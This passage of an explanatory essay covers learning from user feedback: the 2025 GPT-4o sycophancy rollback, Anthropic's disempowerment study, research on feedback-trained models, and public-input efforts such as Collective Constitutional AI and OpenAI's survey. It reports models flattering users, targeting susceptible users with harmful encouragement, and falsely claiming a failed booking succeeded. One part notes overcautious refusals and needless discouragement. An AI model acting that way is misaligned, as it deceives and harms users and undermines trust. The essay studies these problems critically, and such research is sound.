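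The New York Times found evidence of a clearer warning, in an article that Khaleej Times also ran as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The accounts differ on how plainly the testers put their concerns, but in both, people who knew the model well noticed something that the measures of approval had missed.

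OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI reduced the effects without retraining the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

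That week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In a fuller, more cautious account on 2 May, it said the new thumbs reward had probably amplified the change, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account compares versions of the update trained with and without that reward, so the size of its effect is unknown. The reward is also unlikely to be the whole cause, because the March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too, according to The Decoder.

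Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that models can be sycophantic after learning only to predict text, and a failure to reproduce it on OpenAI's models. It also cites a formal argument that training against a reward model can amplify biases in people's choices. The 2023 finding and the formal argument could both be true, since preference training can strengthen sycophancy that a model already had.

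### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This is the promise most likely to have stopped the April update, which had done well on OpenAI's measures at the time. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, explain the known limitations of even small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers may be unusually keen on new models, so their feedback could be misleadingly positive, as the A/B test results were.

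Another plan was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is difficult because HH had also done well on whether people came back each day, a measure that looks beyond single responses.

Later tests showed less sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But OpenAI still learned from users' approval. It continuously trains GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each message, on signals that include which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

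In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about mental and emotional distress. The company also created a new set of tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI made these measurements itself and used language models to grade many of the responses.

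The same month, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities, according to The Decoder. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Because the researchers changed the tone themselves, this is evidence that warmth can cause errors, though not that OpenAI's particular changes did.

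*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist its users may also ignore valid corrections. A test for sycophancy therefore has to distinguish between a model that abandons a right answer under pressure and one that abandons a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at different stages of training, counts only the first, known as regressive sycophancy.

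### What Anthropic found in rated conversations

The GPT-4o case involved one update that people noticed within days. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues, looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

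For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest might believe an AI that wrongly tells her the land is only scrub. She might know the facts but give in to pressure to judge the project as if jobs mattered more to her than they do. Or she might let the AI draft a public comment that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

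| Type | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusional belief | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe or a severe case as moderate.

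To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same ratings to about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these conversations overall, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential, for all three types.

The share of thumbs-up was below average when people showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But the share stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and they had no reason to mark down a claim they still believed.

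### Why the ratings do not establish cause

These figures do not show that users prefer disempowering answers, because nobody rated an alternative answer to the same message. Suppose 10% of rated conversations come from people seeking personal guidance, who rate generously. Half the answers they get are balanced and half are disempowering, and they give a thumbs-up to 90% of the balanced ones and 85% of the disempowering ones. Everyone else gets only balanced answers and gives a thumbs-up to 78% of them. Disempowering answers would then have an approval rate of 85%, compared with 79% overall, even though the people who got them liked balanced answers more.

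The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as software and relationships, do not explain it. But people asking about the same subject can differ in how generously they rate. A thumbs-up also covers the whole conversation, so the user may have been reacting to a useful paragraph elsewhere. To establish cause, researchers would need to assign users at random to more or less directive answers, and ideally ask for their opinion again some weeks later.

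The researchers ran a controlled test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers selected the answer the reward model scored highest out of a small number, then repeated this with larger and larger numbers. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, a growing share of the selected answers would be disempowering.

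Their share barely changed in either direction. This is less worrying than the thumbs data, but training against this reward model alone would probably not remove the behaviour. The model that graded the answers was also inconsistent. In one conversation, a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due asked Claude to "just decide for me". Two answers both advised eating first and then returning to the report. The reward model scored the one that gave orders 0.84 and the one that handed the decision back −0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this gap would predict that raters choose the orders 73% of the time. Many people would find the orders more helpful, though the grader classed that answer as disempowering.

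### Singling out susceptible users

A model could also learn to please most people with good answers and a few with harmful ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users, before the GPT-4o case, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model answered the users, who reacted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked, and used the updated model in the next round.

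In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

The researchers then made only some of the therapist's users susceptible. The background information for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the information for the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

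Some arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users approve of careful advice 80% of the time. The other 2% approve of it 40% of the time, but they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. The approval rates are then:

Careful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 79.2%

Encouragement for the 2% only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 80.2%

An A/B test that counted approval would record an improvement of one percentage point.

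Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in the version with 2% susceptible users, probably because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved scores on the public tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying but taught it to discourage people from travelling, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

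The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice, because the background information described each user's character. But the results also held when that information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, and real chatbots can learn a lot about people from memory and long conversations. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

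Later work, including Kongsilp's experiments with simulated customers, has tested parts of this. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that repeatedly training a model on its own output can gradually make it misaligned, even when nobody intends harm. One of its experiments continually updates a model using simulated users who only give praise and readily accept refusals. Meta's trial of heart reactions involved real users, but it was impossible to tell from the average change in hearts whether a small group was getting worse advice.

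*Who's in Charge?* found that disempowerment potential in real conversations with Claude was more common among people who seemed more vulnerable. This fits what Williams and colleagues feared, but it does not show that training taught Claude to single these people out. Someone in a crisis may simply ask Claude to make more decisions. A better test would give a model the same request with different information about the user, before and after training on users' reactions. Developers could do this without exposing real users to the answers.

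### Who is left to give feedback

A live feedback loop can also change who its voters are. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and 70 of them like its new style while 30 do not. If half of the 30 leave, 85 people remain:

approval before = 70/100 = 70%

approval after = 70/85 = 82%

The model's approval rating has risen by 12 percentage points, although the model hasn't changed and nobody is better served. The next round of training uses feedback from the 85 users who stayed. If they chose between this style and a plainer one, the gap in reward scores would grow from about 0.85 to 1.54, so training would favour this style more strongly and could drive away more of the people who dislike it.

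Counting visits instead of approval may not reveal the problem. If all 100 people visited three times a week before the change, they made 300 visits. If 15 then leave, the 70 who like the new style visit four times a week, and the other 15 continue to visit three times, the total rises to 325. A developer could see both approval and use increase after losing 15% of its users.

People can also stop giving feedback without closing their accounts. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some people who noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. They would still count as users, but later ratings would not include their views on its conversation.

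To avoid this, a developer can follow a fixed group of people and count those who leave. An A/B test that did so would still record 70 satisfied people out of 100, provided it ran long enough for the 15 to leave. A test that started after those 15 had left would miss them, because it would recruit from the remaining 85.

It is hard to tell how much this happens in practice. The share of rated Claude conversations with a thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while moderate or severe disempowerment potential also became more common. Claude may have improved in most respects and become more disempowering in some. But Anthropic's researchers point out that new models can change who uses Claude and who rates it. Better models also leave people with fewer basic failures to complain about, which would raise approval and make personal conversations a larger share of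 the remaining rated conversations. Disempowerment potential became more common even within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

GPT-4o's users also gave feedback on its successor, and many objected when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the powerful bonds that people can form with a model. Some of the people judging GPT-5 had therefore become attached to GPT-4o, whose tone OpenAI had shaped partly by training on users' approval.

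### Do real users expose the problem?

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor's argument that real users help expose reward hacking. Within three days of the release, users' feedback helped reveal a problem that OpenAI's automated tests had missed.

But the people in the A/B test were real users too, and OpenAI released the update because they approved of it. A programmer who wants code is annoyed when her assistant asks needless questions, but someone who wants reassurance may be happy with flattery, so the hack satisfies the person who is supposed to expose it. In April, users' written complaints were more useful than the reactions OpenAI had counted, but they came when the change was sudden and obvious. The same change spread over ten small updates might have drawn far fewer complaints.

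Some of the people most affected did not complain. The New York Times article, which ran under the same title in The Star (2025), describes emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received in March 2025, the month before the update. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. In hindsight, the emails were among the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. A system that counts approval would have recorded these people as satisfied.

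## What happens when developers ask the public?

Users' reactions show whether people liked an answer, but not which rules they think a model should follow with everyone. Some developers have therefore asked members of the public what those rules should be. Anthropic once used the answers to train a model as an experiment, and OpenAI has used such answers to revise its Model Spec. In both cases, staff and their partners made many decisions between collecting the answers and acting on them.

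### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tested whether the public could supply a model's principles. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. Training then uses these choices much as RLHF uses raters' choices. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution that Claude used at the time.

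For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 people who matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match race because they relied on a survey company's demographic categories. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in the previous few months. In pilots without this requirement, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The requirement solved that problem but excluded people who did not follow AI and might have wanted different things from it.

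The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderation by the Collective Intelligence Project left 275 statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, also cites a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. The participants could therefore influence how the chatbot behaved but not who could use it.

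Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. If 86% of each group agree, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group to pass.

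*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern. The scoring rule partly prevents this, because either group could block a principle the other wanted. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds in the votes, so a small minority spread across both could still lose every vote.

The rule also kept the questions that divided people most out of the constitution. The researchers excluded one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. When a user asks about such a conflict, the model's answer will come from some other part of its training. The principles that passed can also conflict with one another, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those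 conflicts.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until the new one also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". Merging kept an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it. Anthropic was unsure whether this was right, since keeping the duplicates would have preserved more of what the majority thought.

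About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, balance, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

### How the public's model differed

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the data about which responses people found helpful. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

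The two models were about equally capable. The public's model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the other model answered 72.4% correctly. On school mathematics problems, the public's model scored 85.6% and the other scored 85.2%. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. The models differed slightly on harm, by 22 Elo points, which means that raters would prefer one to the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

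The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. The reduction was especially large for disability and physical appearance, and the public's principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability.

The two models also handled some sensitive questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model declined more often, since the Americans who wrote its constitution had asked it to be impartial. This probably explains why its survey answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by two or three percentage points, across the political spectrum.

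None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic also used the same prompts to train both models, and later called this a probable mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. If no prompt involves disability, for example, the grader has no occasion to apply a principle about it.

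Early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for harmful responses they had never given, because the training had put too much weight on avoiding harm. Anthropic reduced that weight. The project's leaders doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI. Members of the public who write a constitution still depend on a company's specialists to train a model on it.

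### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI started with its existing rules when it sought public input. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and early findings led to some changes in the February 2025 Model Spec. The company acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a more ambitious survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. They also supplied the rankings and criteria in the CoVal dataset.

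Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the right answer. Every prompt came with four responses: three that OpenAI had generated to represent different realistic opinions about how to answer, and one written by GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, which is a long document.

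To compare these rankings with the written rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (GPT-5 Thinking) instructed to read the Model Spec and rank the same four responses according to its rules. OpenAI's staff knew what the rules were supposed to mean, but could not have produced the hundreds of thousands of rankings the project needed.

People agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about the limits on what a model may say in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

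The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, so it may not reflect how much people support the rules themselves. The Model Spec can't settle every case, and OpenAI points out that the Ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it ranked responses in the cases left open. If the same model would agree with people 75% of the time without seeing the Model Spec, the document would account for only five of the 80 points. Having the model rank the responses with and without the rules would show how much difference they make.

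The choice of prompts also affects the figure. A survey with more questions about erotica and fewer about honesty would probably have found less agreement. Collective Constitutional AI also found high consensus, but its participants voted on general statements such as "AI should be respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's participants had to choose between actual responses, which brought out more of those disagreements.

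### From rankings to rules

A ranking shows which response someone prefers, but it doesn't show which rule they would support. OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into rules, focusing on cases where people and the Ranker disagreed most.

In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and people's explanations, looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed a change to the Model Spec. The Ranker then reranked the responses under the changed rules. If its rankings moved closer to the participants', the proposal went forward. OpenAI tried giving the reasoning model either large batches of conversations, to help it find broad patterns, or single conversations, to help it notice subtle problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

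In the other method, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether each participant's explanation supported the proposal, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read every response if there are many more participants.

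Both methods have the problem that several rules can fit the same rankings. Suppose people rank a speech written for an election candidate above a refusal to write it. They might support a rule that allows political speeches for a general audience, or one that allows any political message a user requests. Either rule would improve agreement on this prompt. The rules differ only when a user requests something like a letter that exploits one voter's fears, so the survey can't distinguish between them unless it includes such a case.

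The obvious way to check a proposed rule is to show it to participants, with examples of what it would change, and ask whether it is what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that only this would establish what participants wanted, but it did not check its final proposals with them. It wrote the proposals after the survey and rewrote them during internal review, so a check would have required another round. In later work on CoVal, researchers brought back many of the same people to rank new responses, but not to approve rules.

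### What reached the Model Spec

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes to a principle. It was less willing to change rules that users and outside developers cannot override. Its reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the announcement, describes three of the decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October, shows what had happened to them two months later:

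| Proposal | OpenAI's decision in August | Model Spec in October |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a model may write political content for a broad audience | Adopted | Allows it, whatever the political topic |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Still prohibits content designed to manipulate their views |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product development | Still allows it only in specific circumstances |

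The adopted change appears in the October version of the Model Spec, which contains the phrase "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" that LLMBase quotes from the August announcement. The change clarified the principle without altering it. On the other two proposals, participants wanted things the Model Spec did not allow, and the October version still did not allow them.

The survey may still have influenced later decisions. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a shift in its approach to sexual content in ChatGPT. One observer quoted in Fortune (2025) thought the announcement was meant to show users who had demanded the change that the company was listening. It is unclear from the timing whether the shift was due to the survey, users' complaints or commercial considerations. Users have also won changes without any survey. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, a group petitioned for the old model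 and OpenAI eventually brought it back, although the petitioners were self-selected and represented only themselves.

Even an adopted rule may have little effect on a model's answers. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed published rules, with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of one of the refused proposals. For these figures, gpt-4.1 judged its own answers, so mistakes it can't recognise may not have been counted.

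In March 2026, OpenAI released its own set of tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible. It reported that its newer models followed the rules better, though a small part of the improvement came from testing older models against rules written after their release. It still said it was investing in collective alignment.

### Surveys and deliberation

OpenAI's participants judged each response without considering the wider consequences of allowing it. Someone could favour erotica for adults, for instance, without thinking about how to keep it from children or whether users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI says the survey left out both considerations.

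Unlike respondents to such a survey, participants in a citizens' assembly hear from experts, question them and discuss the tradeoffs with one another before deciding. Polis falls between the two, since people can introduce ideas the organisers had not thought of and vote on other people's, but they don't discuss them. Huang and colleagues think discussion between participants could have produced a more considered result. They also suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour, so that they can see what an abstract principle would mean in practice.

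The extra depth takes more of participants' time. Surveying 1,000 people for half an hour each takes 500 hours in total. An assembly of 100 people that meets for four six-hour days takes 2,400 hours, nearly five times as many, not counting the time of experts and organisers. If both groups are random samples and split about evenly on a question, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the survey and 10 for the assembly. An assembly will therefore usually be a less accurate measure of what the public currently thinks, but it can show what people conclude after considering the matter.

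Surveys are also easier to repeat than assemblies. A developer could ask the same questions before every major revision of its rules and see how opinions change. Repeating an assembly would be expensive, but it would help test how much the conclusions depend on which experts spoke or on a few confident people leading the discussion.

Outsiders can also repeat the analysis without consulting the public again. Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes and the code that turned those votes into a constitution, so someone else could choose a different cut-off and see which principles would change. OpenAI published its survey data too, but its automated method is harder to reproduce because, as the company notes, a different reasoning model might interpret the rules differently.

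A developer could combine the two approaches. It could use a large survey to find where people disagree with its rules, ask an assembly to consider a few of those disputes in depth, and then survey a new sample on the assembly's exact wording. This would address OpenAI's failure to check its proposals with participants. It would also show whether people outside the assembly found its conclusions acceptable.

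### Who should have the final say?

OpenAI decided which of the public's proposals to accept, although it wrote in its report on the survey that no single institution should define how AI behaves for everyone. It had also chosen the prompts and generated the responses. In the earlier project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose which country to consult, what counted as irrelevant and how much agreement a principle needed. Critics can reasonably say that a company running such a project greatly influences the result even before it makes the final decision.

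OpenAI's main defence is that its reviewers had to consider risks that participants could not see. A person who reads one persuasive letter to one voter may rightly think it harmless, but the company also has to consider the risk of someone using its models to write a million such letters, each tailored to its reader. A model also cannot reliably tell who is asking. In one example in the October Model Spec, a father of two daughters wants the model to change his mind about a candidate. The Spec advises against tailored persuasion even in this case, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

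This is a good reason to refuse the proposal, but the participants could have considered the risk too. Nothing about mass persuasion is secret, so OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked whether they still wanted the change. Their agreement would have given the rule much stronger support, and if they had disagreed, outsiders could have weighed the two positions. OpenAI itself concluded that more consequential changes would first need more deliberation and expert input.

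The argument is stronger when a company cannot publish what it knows, such as a way around a safeguard. It could then show the evidence to independent experts, who could report whether it justifies overruling the public. The argument is weaker for product plans, which OpenAI's reviewers also considered. A planned product may be a good practical reason to delay a change, but it reflects the company's own interest and is not evidence about what would be best for the public.

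Neither project gave its participants authority in Coyne's sense. Anthropic trained the public's model for research, and OpenAI never agreed to be bound by its survey. Advice can still be valuable, and OpenAI published the proposals it refused, so others could see where it had overruled people. Huang and colleagues were also careful not to present their constitution as the will of the American public. Before consulting people, a developer that wanted to go further could name the questions they would decide.

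The questions could also be broader. Huang and colleagues warn that consulting people about a model's principles might distract from the need for public input into other parts of AI development, such as organisational and governance decisions. A person might care less about how politely a chatbot discusses politics than about whether her employer should use it to judge her work, which neither project covered.

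## Why is it hard to hear from affected communities?

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score job applications. The recruiter is the user, so she sees the scores and can give a bad one a thumbs-down or complain to the supplier. The scores matter more to the applicants, who never see them. Rejected applicants usually don't know why they were rejected, or whether software was involved.

The recruiter's feedback cannot replace the applicants' feedback. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them could do the job well, including 40 who once took time off work because of illness. The tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment, so none of the 40 is among the 50 people the recruiter interviews. She finds 45 of the 50 suitable and rates the tool highly. A fair tool would have put about nine people with gaps among the 45, but she would still have found 45 suitable people and given it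 the same rating, so more feedback from her would not reveal the difference.

An affected community is a group whose members bear the consequences of a system, whether or not they use the system. The 40 applicants belong to one, although they have never met and don't know they have anything in common.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell which of the others were breaking the law and which were exempt.

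### Finding people and getting them to take part

A developer that wanted to hear from rejected applicants would first have to find out who they were. The employer has their names, but the tool's supplier may not, and the company that trained the underlying model is even less likely to have them. Even the employer's list omits people who couldn't apply, such as a blind person whose screen reader could not read the form.

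Demographic categories only partly help researchers reach affected communities. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of what marginalised communities want from chatbots, recruited women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asian people in the United States. The researchers chose these groups partly because they have historically been marginalised and partly because it was feasible to recruit them, and they acknowledge that each group is large and varied. People with gaps in their employment would be harder to recruit, since no census category or obvious organisation covers them.

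The usual feedback channels mostly reach people outside the affected communities. Only people using a product see its thumbs-down button, and companies that supply raters can reach only people who have signed up for paid online work. Trade unions, charities and patients' groups can reach people these channels miss. But their leaders may not share their members' views, and many affected people don't belong to any organisation.

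Language requirements exclude more people. Bergman and colleagues required fluent English and held their discussions by video. Recent immigrants who spoke little English could not have taken part, though they might have had the most to lose from a chatbot's bad visa advice. Some newer projects have lowered this barrier. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is mostly in languages other than English, and OpenAI's 2025 survey let participants explain their choices in their native language. But neither project selected people because an AI system had affected them, so including more languages did not by itself bring in people like the rejected applicants.

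Taking part also requires time. Bergman and colleagues paid each of their 44 participants $150 for a half-hour survey and a 90-minute discussion. The total was $6,600, which a large company can easily afford. But higher pay wouldn't allow a care worker who learns her shifts the day before to commit to a video call next Thursday.

Some people have been consulted before and seen nothing change. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how some cities require public workshops before approving a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what people ask for. Residents who have been ignored in this way have a good reason to refuse the next invitation. If the people who still accept are those who trust the organisers most, the consultation will also make a project look more popular than it is.

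Small groups are hard to hear even in a large, well-run survey. If one person in 200 belongs to a group, a representative sample of 1,000 people will include about five of them. Suppose a system seriously harms one in 100 members of the group. The chance that at least one of the five has experienced the harm is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The survey would need 299 members of the group for a 95% chance of finding at least one such person. A representative sample of the whole population would need nearly 60,000 people to include that many. Giving the five more weight cannot add an experience that none of them has had. Recruiting directly from the group is far cheaper. A discussion can also be useful without being statistically precise, because one person who explains how a system failed her can tell the developer something it didn't know.

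Finally, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will use it for. Engineers building a tool to screen job applications can at least ask applicants about it, but the company that trains the underlying model may be preparing it for thousands of uses, including some that nobody has thought of. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) compares two questions that someone might ask a high-school teacher. The first is whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The second is what could go wrong if her school used a particular AI tutor in her classroom. She is an expert on the second question but has no special knowledge of the first.

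### When participation helps only the organiser

Some critics think overcoming these obstacles would not be enough, because developers can consult people mainly for their own benefit. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Much of the feedback that trains AI systems is participation as work. People who label images, solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, or correct a system's mistakes improve somebody else's product, often without pay and sometimes without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out, and paying those who take part. By this standard, a company that trains on users' conversations by default falls short even if it offers an opt-out, because users can too easily overlook that they are participating.

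Consultation, such as a workshop or a survey, is short, and the organiser sets its terms. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which people help to decide what gets built. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well, and call justice in corporate design almost an oxymoron. One reason is cost, since a company makes money by selling the same product in many places, while a partnership needs continued work in each place.

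*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the concern to Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of public participation on a ladder by how much power they gave people. Arnstein wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She argued that such participation lets those in charge claim they considered every side while only some benefit.

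Two language projects outside the United States are examples of communities holding a larger share of power. Masakhane is an online community that works on African languages, which translation software has often neglected. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves without entry requirements or fixed roles, and voted on their meeting agendas. The same person might supply sentences in her language, judge translations and help build a model. Their translation project produced 46 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

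Birhane and colleagues admire the project but warn that large companies could take the results without supporting the community. A company with more computing power could use the published data to improve a commercial translator and might profit more from it than the speakers who supplied the data.

Māori speakers in New Zealand tried to prevent this. Over ten days in 2018, a project called Te Hiku recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, which was enough to start building tools such as speech recognition. The community then refused to share the recordings with companies and wrote its own rules for their use. It argued that outsiders with no connection to the language should not shape the language's future, and that Māori people should build anything made from the data and be the first to benefit from it.

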